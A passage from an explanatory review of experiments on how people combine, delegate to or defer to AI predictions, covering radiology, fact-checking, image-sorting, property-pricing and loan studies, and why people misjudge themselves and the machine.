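- **Low overlap, below 50%.** Even a weak machine helps the person, and the assisted person does best until the machine is well ahead of her. At 45% overlap, under the same assumptions as in the table, the machine does better alone once it has about 1.5 times as much information as she has.
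- **Intermediate overlap, from 50% to an upper limit (75% in this example).** A weak machine makes the person worse, so it is better not to show her its output. At 67% overlap, the assisted person does best only while the machine has between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as much information as she has.
- **High overlap, above that limit.** The assisted person never does best. The person should decide alone until the machine overtakes her, and the machine should decide alone after that.

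All three patterns end in automation because the person keeps double-counting information, even though she may still have cues that the machine can never get. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would always do at least as well as the machine alone, so the result assumes that people don't learn to use the machine better as it improves. Amin and colleagues conclude that training and better interfaces could postpone the point at which automation becomes the better choice. They also propose training machines to predict what people miss.

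However, they compare only the person alone, the machine alone and the person with the machine's advice. A formula could instead take the radiologist's estimate, correct for the overlap and combine it with the machine's. This would preserve what only she knows without asking her to do the arithmetic. The formula would need data on how her errors are related to the machine's, which few hospitals are likely to have.

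Amin and colleagues also leave an important test of the model, measuring overlap in real workplaces, to future research. They argue that overlap stays roughly constant as machines improve, provided the machines keep using the same information. That condition no longer holds if a mammogram model starts reading patient files and gains information that previously only the radiologist had, such as a patient's surgery last year.

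### Radiologists, an algorithm and the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied what professionals know that a machine doesn't and how they use its predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 algorithm called CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and based its predictions on the image alone.

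The radiologists estimated the probability of each possible finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most read each case once. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions, and 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how the same person's opinion of the same case changed.

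Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged judgement of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well probabilities separate patients who have a finding from those who don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ideal combination of a radiologist's report and the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' reports contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

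Showing radiologists the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there.

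To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, where 1 is the correct weight. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction only 0.26, and they treated the two as independent, an error called correlation neglect. Correlation neglect can move people in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still gets closer to the right answer. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. A prediction of 30% may look alarming for an uncommon finding, but it can be mildly reassuring to a radiologist who has already allowed for the suspicious shadow.

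In 22.5% of the readings, treating the sources as independent pointed in the opposite direction from the correct calculation, and in these cases the AI's predictions made the radiologists less accurate. Giving the AI little weight may have limited the loss of accuracy, if under-trust offsets double counting as the MIT team found.

These results led Agarwal and colleagues to favour giving each case to either the AI or a radiologist. They used the AI's prediction to work out whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should decide each case. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than with a radiologist making the final decision. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Seeing the predictions also made readings take about 4% longer.

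For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy left nearly every case to the AI if a missed finding cost less than $100. Even when a missed finding was extremely costly, the policy involved radiologists in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI. It would have assigned many more cases to radiologists with AI help if they had correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information. The best policy therefore depends on how these radiologists used the predictions, and better training could change it.

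These numbers call for caution because the researchers calculated the policy from existing readings and did not try it out. A radiologist who knows that she receives only the doubtful cases may read them differently. The five specialists who set the standard had also read the clinical histories, which may have favoured radiologists who saw them too, although the main results held under other ways of setting the standard. The histories gave radiologists an advantage over the model because privacy rules, and the work of removing names from records by hand, had made such data hard to use for training. A hospital that solved those problems could give the histories to the model.

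The experiment also couldn't show what happens after months of practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some rejected half of the flags and others almost none. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists clearly came to rely on the tool more, but the falling rejection rate does not show that they had learned which flags to reject, because it measures how often they agreed with the AI, not whether they were right to.

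### Working out the division from data

A hospital can't test every possible rule for dividing cases between people and a machine, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a way to choose one without doing so. The first step is to measure how often people are right when they see each possible prediction from the machine. This accuracy is called V(x), where x is the machine's stated probability that the answer is "yes". If the machine is well calibrated, it is right with probability x when it answers "yes" and 1 − x when it answers "no". The machine should decide alone when the higher of those two probabilities exceeds V(x), and people should decide the other cases. The method needs no theory of how people think, but it assumes that their accuracy depends only on the probability they see.

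In the first stage of a fact-checking experiment, 1,501 online participants judged 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. They could look things up, and they also saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access. When the estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, clearly better than a coin toss. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by accepting GPT-4o's answer.

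In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried several ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the machine's predictions | 72.3% |
| Machine alone | 73.3% |
| Machine decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% |
| Machine decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its predictions | 74.9% |

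The method had predicted the results to within 1.6 percentage points. Dividing the statements between the participants and the machine worked better than using the machine alone, so the participants contributed something. Showing them the machine's predictions on their share added only 0.2 points, which was not a significant difference. The machine was unsure about these statements, so its predictions contained little information. Even a statistical rule that combined people's answers with the machine's as well as possible reached only 75.3%.

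When the fact-checkers had to decide every case, the predictions raised their accuracy by 3.4 points, whereas the radiologists gained nothing significant on average. This may be partly because the fact-checkers' information overlapped less with the AI's. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same X-ray, while the fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not. The fact-checkers' assessments were also only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's among true statements and among false ones (0.13 and 0.20), so they had little shared information to count twice. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the difference in results is in the direction that Amin and colleagues' model predicts.

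The fact-checkers mainly made a different mistake: trusting themselves too much. On the scale used for the radiologists, they gave the machine a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the machine would add only 0.1.

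They also estimated how a better machine would change the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. With GPT-4o, the best policy gave people 45.5% of the sample and beat the machine alone by 2.3 points. With Sol, it gave them 13.9% and beat the machine alone by 0.4 points. The estimate uses people's earlier results and assumes that they would do as well on the statements where Sol is uncertain as they did on those where GPT-4o was uncertain. If the statements where Sol is uncertain are harder, people would contribute even less. People who check facts against Wikipedia also have few chances to know something a model can't find, unlike a doctor who has just examined a patient.

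### Does expertise bring self-knowledge?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compare the two experiments and suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. If that is right, experts have self-knowledge as well as domain knowledge, and should be good at recognising when they need the machine. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two studies used different tasks and estimation methods.

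Research on experts' confidence is less favourable. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) compared how confident experts and non-experts were in their judgements and concluded that experts are more certain of what they know, but that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know" (quoted in Barksdale, *The Overconfidence Game*). This would be a problem when people and machines share decisions, because an expert unaware of the gaps in her knowledge would handle the cases herself where the machine could have helped her.

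Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found something closer to the opposite. True experts were less likely than other people to claim knowledge they did not have, while people who merely considered themselves experts were more likely to do so. This may be compatible with Han and Dunning's result, because recognising that you know nothing about a subject is different from recognising that a particular judgement is wrong. A radiologist might readily admit that she has never heard of a rare syndrome and still be certain of a mistaken reading. Recognising wrong judgements matters more for dividing cases, so Han and Dunning's result is more relevant here. Atir and colleagues' result is a reason not to choose a team's expert by asking people how expert they are.

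Self-knowledge seems to affect how much people gain from a machine. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) re-analysed the readings of the same 227 radiologists across 15 findings. Their average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Martin measured calibration by the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI. Among those with similar calibration, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained about 0.7 points less.

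An earlier experiment by Caplin and colleagues, including Martin, found the same pattern in online participants who judged whether people in photographs were over 21, so the pattern doesn't seem to be limited to amateurs or to professionals. But it is not firmly established among radiologists. The link with calibration was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses, including one limited to readings with the clinical history and one that compared confidence with accuracy in ten separate bands. A 2024 analysis of 140 of the radiologists by Yu and colleagues found that unassisted performance did not consistently predict who would benefit from assistance.

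Martin's main measure also compares only averages. It covers calibration but not discrimination, so the study can't show whether the radiologists who gained most were better at recognising their own mistakes.

Less accurate radiologists gained more, as one would expect, because they have more mistakes to correct. In Amin and colleagues' model, too, the machine's marginal value falls as the person's own information improves. But an expert who gains little from the machine may still add to it by catching its errors. A hospital that chose its radiologists by how much they improved with AI could therefore end up with those the model could most easily replace.

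## Can people tell which cases to hand to the machine?

A radiologist who delegates scans to a model must choose which ones before she sees its answers. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people make this kind of choice in four experiments on sorting photographs. People were bad at choosing which photographs to hand to the machine, although the machine was good at choosing which to hand to them. The researchers attributed the poor delegation to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people could not tell which photographs they would get wrong.

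### One hundred photographs

The photographs showed everyday objects and animals and came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. For each photograph, participants chose one of ten labels, each illustrated by 13 example pictures. The machine was Inception v3, an image-recognition network from Google. It gives each answer a score that can be read as the probability that the answer is right. Its scores on the 100 photographs averaged 0.769, and it classified 77 of them correctly, so its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

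For the first experiment, in August 2018, Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned them to three groups at random:

- **People alone (149 people)** classified every photograph themselves.
- **Delegation (154 people)** could press a button to hand any photograph to the machine. They knew how accurate it was overall but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for each right answer, whether it was theirs or the machine's.
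- **Deferral (146 people)** also classified every photograph. The researchers then paired each person with the machine and used the person's answer wherever the machine's score fell below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegate to the machine | 74.0% |
| Machine alone | 77.0% |
| Machine defers to people | 87.0% |
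| Perfect allocation | 89.9% |

The delegators did slightly better than people working alone, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they did worse than the machine. Anyone who delegated all 100 cases would have scored 77%. But deferral beat the machine by ten points. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the machine alone, so even people who were poor at the task usually helped.

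Delegating photographs to the machine could have improved accuracy more than having the machine defer to people. People working alone got about 28 photographs wrong, and the machine was right on about 18 of those. The machine got 23 wrong, and people were right on about 13 of those. A person who knew which photographs she would get wrong could therefore have gained about 18 points by delegating them. The delegators gained about 2, while the machine gained 10 of a possible 13 by deferring.

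### Looking for the cause

To see what went wrong, Fügener and colleagues measured each photograph's difficulty by the share of people working alone who classified it correctly. They counted 59 photographs as easy, because at least 70% of people got them right, and 41 as hard.

People delegated sensibly on the easy photographs. Their delegation rate fell from about 18% for photographs that 70% of people classified correctly to about 2% for those that everyone did. On the hard photographs, the rate stayed between 17% and 19%, whether only a fifth of people could classify the photograph or two thirds could.

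There were three possible explanations. People might not have thought of a good rule for delegating, might have been unwilling to use the machine, or might have misjudged which photographs they could classify. The second experiment, with 453 new participants, tried to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised another group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4. For the remaining group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

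| Group | Photographs delegated | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation but did not significantly raise accuracy. Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was just significant (p = 0.048). Neither group did measurably better than the machine alone.

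People in all three groups handed photographs to the machine more often when they felt less certain about them. But their certainty was a poor guide to difficulty on the hard photographs. In the free-choice group, it averaged about 2.8 on those photographs, almost regardless of how difficult they were. On the easy photographs, it rose from about 2.9 for the most difficult to 3.9 for those that everyone got right. Fügener and colleagues concluded that people "did not know what they knew".

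One plausible reason is that many hard photographs have a wrong answer that looks right. Someone who mistakes one breed of dog for another may feel no doubt, so a rule of handing cases to the machine when unsure can't help her.

The third experiment, in February 2021, tested whether feedback would help. After each photograph, 141 people saw their own answer, the machine's answer and the correct one, while a similar number got no feedback. With feedback, accuracy was 54.4% and the delegation rate was 12.4%, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% without it. Neither difference was significant. People's certainty was still unrelated to difficulty on the hard photographs.

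However, the people in this experiment did far worse than those in 2018, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. At least one person in each group got only 7% right, less than the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. People who aren't trying are unlikely to learn from feedback, so the experiment is weak evidence that feedback can't improve self-knowledge.

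### How much did people know about themselves?

The finding about hard photographs is easy to overstate, because Fügener and colleagues compared people's certainty with how difficult each photograph was for people in general. A delegator needs to know how difficult it is for her. A dog breeder, for example, should keep the photographs of dogs that other people find hard. If people had different expertise and each delegated the photographs they themselves found hard, their delegation could be excellent yet unrelated to average difficulty.

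The accuracy of people's answers at each level of certainty is a more direct test. The researchers report it for the photographs that the free-choice group kept:

| Stated certainty | Answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 1 (uncertain) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (certain) | 87% |

People's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. People who score 71.7% alone should reach about 73.5% if they hand over a random third of the photographs, because the machine is only slightly better than they are on average. The group with the enforced rule handed over a third based on certainty and scored 77.5%. If this group was about as good at the task as the people who worked alone in the first experiment, choosing by certainty rather than at random added about four points.

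A gain of four points is still far less than perfect self-knowledge would have brought. Even when people were fully certain, they were wrong about one time in eight, and the rule made them keep all of those photographs. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the published one. These people could partly tell which of their answers were wrong, but not well enough for their delegation to beat the machine working alone.

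### The trouble with "delegate when unsure"

The rule in the second experiment may also have contributed to the result. Fügener and colleagues justify it by arguing that handing over a task you can't do never lowers the score, however good or bad your partner is. This is true if you are certain to get the task wrong, but someone who is unsure may well be right, and then the partner's ability matters.

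Let h be the probability that the person is right on a particular case, and m the probability that the machine is right on it. Then:

expected gain from delegating = m − h

The rule "delegate when unsure" is based only on the person's chance of being right, not the machine's. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of classifying a blurred photograph correctly. If the machine is right on 77% of all photographs but only 45% of blurred ones, delegating lowers the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points. If the person is 90% sure about a photograph of a kind the machine almost never gets wrong, they should still delegate.

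The researchers set the cut-off by the machine's overall accuracy, which was 77%. They expected people to be right less often than that when their certainty was 1 to 3, and more often when they were fully certain. But the figures from the first experiment imply that the machine was right on about 82% of the photographs that people got right and only 64% of those they got wrong, so it was probably less accurate than usual on the photographs that made people unsure. Delegating at a certainty of 1 or 2 would probably still have improved accuracy, but at 3, where people were right 68% of the time, the gain may have been small.

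To delegate well, people therefore need a sense of the machine's limits as well as their own. Telling them that the machine was 77% accurate gave them its average accuracy but no idea of which cases it gets wrong.

People can also sort cases only so finely. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a theoretical paper, starts from the observation that people delegate by category because some cases look the same to them. Suppose a radiologist reads cloudy scans with 60% accuracy. The scans come in two equally common types, which she can't tell apart. She is right on 90% of the first type and 30% of the second, while the model is right on 50% of the first and 95% of the second. The model's average of 72.5% beats hers, so she sensibly delegates every cloudy scan. If she could tell the types apart, she would keep the first type and delegate the second, and the team would get 92.5% right.

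In this example, she knows her accuracy on cloudy scans exactly, so she isn't overconfident. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* shows that the best machine to delegate to can differ from the one that is most accurate on its own, because the machine's accuracy matters only on the cases that people hand over. The paper also proves that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general. In its simulations, repeatedly updating the machine to suit the cases that users delegated often produced a good delegate, though not always the best one.

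People may also resist the rule because following it means handing over the work they are least able to check. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) quotes a designer, new to the task and sceptical of AI, who said that not knowing how to do the work made them "feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it". The discomfort is reasonable, because someone who delegates a report at work may have to answer for mistakes they couldn't have spotted. In the photograph experiments, only five cents depended on each answer.

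### Would deferral do as well in practice?

The 87% for deferral is a simulated result. Everyone in the experiment classified all 100 photographs in random order, with easy and hard ones mixed, rather than only those the machine passed on. People who received only the deferred photographs might concentrate harder, or might tire of a long run of difficult ones. In an experiment by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, described in a review by Wang and colleagues, people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI passed work to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. This is some evidence that deferral helps in practice, though not necessarily by as much as the simulation suggests.

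The machine's cut-off was also people's average accuracy on these same 100 photographs. An organisation would have to measure that accuracy before it could use the rule, but the exact cut-off mattered little, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 would have given an accuracy above 84%.

A more serious doubt concerns the machine's self-knowledge, because the network was both trained and tested on photographs from ImageNet. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024) accepts that AI often has good metaknowledge, but warns that careless use can produce overconfident predictions and that standard neural networks have no built-in way to estimate their certainty.

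Fügener and colleagues' fourth experiment, in January 2021, addressed part of this problem by lowering the resolution of the photographs. The machine's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, while people working alone got 48.1% right. People who could delegate handed over only 7.6% of the photographs and got 51.2% right, which was not significantly better than working alone. Simulated deferral reached about 63% accuracy with a cut-off of 0.50 and beat both the people and the machine at every cut-off below 0.95.

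This is good evidence that deferral can still work when the machine's accuracy falls sharply. But blurring removes detail the network relies on without changing the subject of the photograph, which is a reason for the network's confidence to fall along with its accuracy. A photograph of something the network was never trained to label could produce a confident mistake. In the language model that Xu and colleagues tested, confidence barely distinguished the suspicious transcripts it had misjudged from those it had judged correctly, so a cut-off on confidence would not have found the mistakes.

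Deferral also worked because people were right on more than half of the photographs that the machine got wrong. The machine's rule uses only its own confidence and people's average accuracy, so, like "delegate when unsure", it doesn't account for how well people will do on a particular case. That did little harm here, but in Xu and colleagues' test, people were no better than the model on the questions it was least sure of, and handing those over gained nothing. A machine can also learn to predict where people will do better, but this requires a record of their past answers.

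These experiments also don't show how well specialists would delegate, because they tested online workers sorting pictures of dogs. A radiologist might delegate better because she cares about her patients, has years of practice and sometimes learns how a case turned out. But it would be a mistake to assume that professionals delegate well. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved metaknowledge, and Han and Dunning's work on experts supports a similar conclusion.

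### Reluctance or misjudgement?

Another common explanation for poor delegation is that people dislike relying on machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people made forecasts and then bet on either a statistical model or a person, usually themselves. Some forecast how well business students would do, and others ranked American states by number of air passengers. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states.

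Before betting, participants had seen the model's results, the person's, both or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though its mistakes were smaller. Of the participants who had seen both sets of results, 83% had seen the model do better than the person, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one.

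Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. When participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards advice from "an algorithm" but only 30% of the way towards the same advice from other people. The pattern was similar when they predicted song rankings and romantic attraction. In another experiment, 88% of participants chose to bet on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. The exception was 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source and forecast less accurately than laypeople when the advice came from an algorithm.

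The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues showed people no record of the algorithm's mistakes, and the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no results were not averse to the model either. Later reviews find that attitudes depend on the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations) that varied with the subject and with what the researchers called the AI. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and the task did not require personal treatment.

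Attitudes like these affect how many cases people hand over, but we can learn little from them about which cases people choose or whether they choose well. Dietvorst and colleagues asked each participant for a single bet, which covered ten forecasts for the business students, so nobody had to sort cases.

Fügener and colleagues argue that their participants were not averse to the machine, because they delegated far more once they had heard the rule. But participants showed signs of some reluctance. In the feedback experiment, people who were right 53% of the time could have earned over a dollar more by delegating every photograph to a machine that was right 77% of the time, but half of them delegated at most two photographs in 100. And when photographs were delegated automatically if people reported less than full certainty, people reported higher certainty. The researchers suggest they may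 have done this to keep photographs from the machine.

Delegating too little was the smaller of the two problems, though. In the first experiment, handing over every photograph would have raised the delegators' score by 3 points, from 74% to 77%, while handing over the right ones would have raised it by about 16 points.

### What people believe about the machine

Fügener and colleagues told their participants how accurate the machine was. Most users of AI have to work this out for themselves, often for one system that does many kinds of work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studies how they do it. For each of 30 items, 240 American adults chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI assistant answer. Each participant did ten items in each of three tasks, in varying order. The tasks were checking sentences for grammar,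 planning trips and answering questions about pictures.

The assistant gave scripted answers that were right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions. After every item, participants saw the assistant's answer and the correct one. They then rated how likely the assistant was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability at the task.

People delegated more when they thought the assistant was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In a statistical model that included both ratings, a 10-point rise in belief about the assistant raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The safer reading is that both matter. The difference between the two effects is about as large as the statistical uncertainty in either, so Biswas and colleagues' conclusion that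 beliefs about the AI are the main driver is too strong.

People also learned slowly. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 60% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had seen nine of its answers. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, one more correct answer should raise her estimate to 64%. People typically moved about half as far, which would put her at 62%. Biswas and colleagues estimated how firm each person's view was by asking in advance how a right or wrong answer would change it. People therefore moved less than their own predictions implied, although errors in those predictions could explain part of the shortfall.

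People's beliefs about the assistant seemed to carry over from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of it began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. This could mean that some people are more optimistic about AI in general, and the link disappeared when Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves. However, that comparison uses only two changes of task per person, and it tends to understate carry-over.

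The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because it rules out personality as an explanation. People's starting belief was about 0.9 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy the assistant had shown in the previous task. Coming from the picture questions instead of the grammar items would therefore raise it by about 5 points. This shows some real carry-over between tasks, though the effect is small.

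General attitudes had a larger effect on first impressions. For each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation, people's starting belief was about 8 points higher. This kind of trust isn't a good guide to quality. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, people who started out more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in the finished work, but graders did not find that work more complete or more valid.

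These results add to the metaknowledge account without overturning it. Biswas and colleagues asked people about their ability at the task as a whole, not about each sentence or picture, and studied how often people delegated rather than whether they picked the right items, so their experiment can't show whether people recognise their own mistakes. It does show that people can misjudge the machine as well as themselves, and better self-knowledge would not correct their view of the machine. A user who knows exactly which sentences she is unsure of would still do worse by handing them to a grammar checker that is right 30% of the time.

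## What helps people delegate better?

To delegate well, a person needs to know how likely she and the machine each are to get a case right, and then act on the comparison. Remedies for poor delegation try to improve her knowledge of herself, her knowledge of the machine, or how she acts on what she knows. In the photograph experiments, neither feedback after every answer nor an explanation of the rule "delegate when unsure" significantly improved accuracy.

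A remedy can change how confident people are, how much they delegate and how accurate the final decisions are, but it often changes one of these without changing the others. For example, people may become more realistic about their own abilities without making better decisions.

### Showing people their own mistakes

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people who overrate themselves make poor use of an AI, and whether exposing their errors helps. They gave 249 online workers two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions. People answered each question alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer, so this was advice rather than delegation. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, people estimated how many they had got right. The results for the first set were:

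| People's estimate of their own score | Final answers right | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 27% | 27% |

In the study by He and colleagues, people who overrated themselves rejected most of the AI's good advice but also gave in to most of its bad advice. The paper concludes that such people rely too little on the AI, but that was only part of their problem.

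The link between self-knowledge and performance also looks stronger in the table than it is, because the researchers grouped people by the gap between their estimated and actual scores. People who had bad luck with the questions scored lower, which made them more likely to land in the "too high" group. With only six questions, luck alone typically raises or lowers a score by about one question.

Between the two sets, about half of the participants took a four-question tutorial. When they got a question wrong, they saw the right answer, why it was right and why their own answer was wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback.

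Of the people who took the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their first score. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions on the first set and 1.14 on the second. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves, a change that was not statistically significant, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have given those who had underrated themselves the illusion that they were better than the AI.

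Luck could produce the same pattern. Someone who scores higher than she expected on six questions has probably been a little lucky, and will tend to do worse on the next six regardless of what happens in between. The reverse holds for people who scored lower than they expected. Even the improvement in the estimates is partly suspect, because the comparison left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right and could only get worse.

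A fairer test is to compare people who took the tutorial with people who did not, on the second set of questions. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how they used the advice. Highlighting the phrases the AI had based its answer on did not help either.

*Designing Against Deskilling* reports almost the opposite result, a change in behaviour without a significant change in self-knowledge. In this 2026 experiment with 704 people, feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking led them to offload less work to an AI assistant. It did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores on a final test or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Offloading less may protect people's skills, which was the aim, but it improves delegation only if they keep the right work.

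### Misjudging oneself or misjudging the machine?

When people use an AI throughout a task and then judge their own performance, they are partly judging the AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on every problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but believed they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study had solved an average of 9.5 without AI.

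In a second experiment with 452 people, the groups with and without AI both overestimated their scores by just under four problems. Those with AI solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1, while those without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. AI raised people's estimates by about as much as it raised their scores, which is evidence against the title's suggestion that AI damages people's judgement of themselves. The researchers had also promised extra money for accurate estimates this time, but the AI users' estimates were no better than in the first experiment.

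The overestimate may have different causes in the two groups. In the first experiment, about 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. When they estimated their own scores, they were in effect estimating ChatGPT's. Participants thought that ChatGPT alone would have solved nearly 18 problems, but it averaged 13.7. Someone who shared that belief and copied ChatGPT's answers would have overestimated her score even if she knew her own abilities perfectly.

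Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only 0.21, so rated understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The ratings were also self-reports, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may simply overrate their test scores too. Both points weaken the popular argument that this finding is a reason not to expect much from AI literacy.

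*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a workshop that improved how students managed a language model during a science task. The students' ratings of their own AI knowledge hardly changed and did not predict how well they managed the model or did on the task, so a questionnaire would have missed most of what the workshop achieved.

### Explaining how the machine works

The clearest success so far came from showing people how a machine reaches its predictions. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments with people working in the relevant field. In one, 149 German estate agents each predicted the listing prices of four flats from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. Before making any predictions, they chose which flats to hand to an AI. They did not see its answers for those flats beforehand, and nobody told them how accurate it was.

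Half of the agents first saw graphs of how each feature affected the AI's predictions on average, along with three worked examples. The others saw only the AI's predictions for three example flats. The table covers the choices agents made after seeing a flat's features. A prediction counts as accurate if it came within 10% of the listing price.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' confidence in their own accuracy | 54% | 44% |
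| Agents' own predictions that were accurate | 11% | 14% |
| Flats handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, all flats | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The explanation of the AI mainly changed how the agents saw themselves. Neither their opinion of the AI's accuracy nor their skill at predicting prices changed significantly. *Knowing (Not) to Know* proposes that an agent starts to doubt her own method when she sees the AI giving weight to something she has ignored. However, better calibration accounted for only about 23% of the rise in delegation, so much of the effect must have had other causes.

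Some of the improvement came from delegating more. If the agents had handed over 54% of the flats instead of 41% but chosen them no better, their average error would have fallen to roughly €290,000. The further drop to €184,000 suggests that they also chose better. This split is rough, because a few expensive flats can dominate an average error in euros and each agent made just three of these choices. The agents would still have done better to hand over every flat, since the AI alone was off by €114,000 on average. Perfect allocation would have cut the error to €92,000.

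The second experiment repeated the test with 200 finance and insurance workers, who predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. The explanation cut their average overestimate of their own accuracy from 11.8 percentage points to 4.2. They delegated 59.1% of the loans instead of 53.5%, and the accuracy of the final predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

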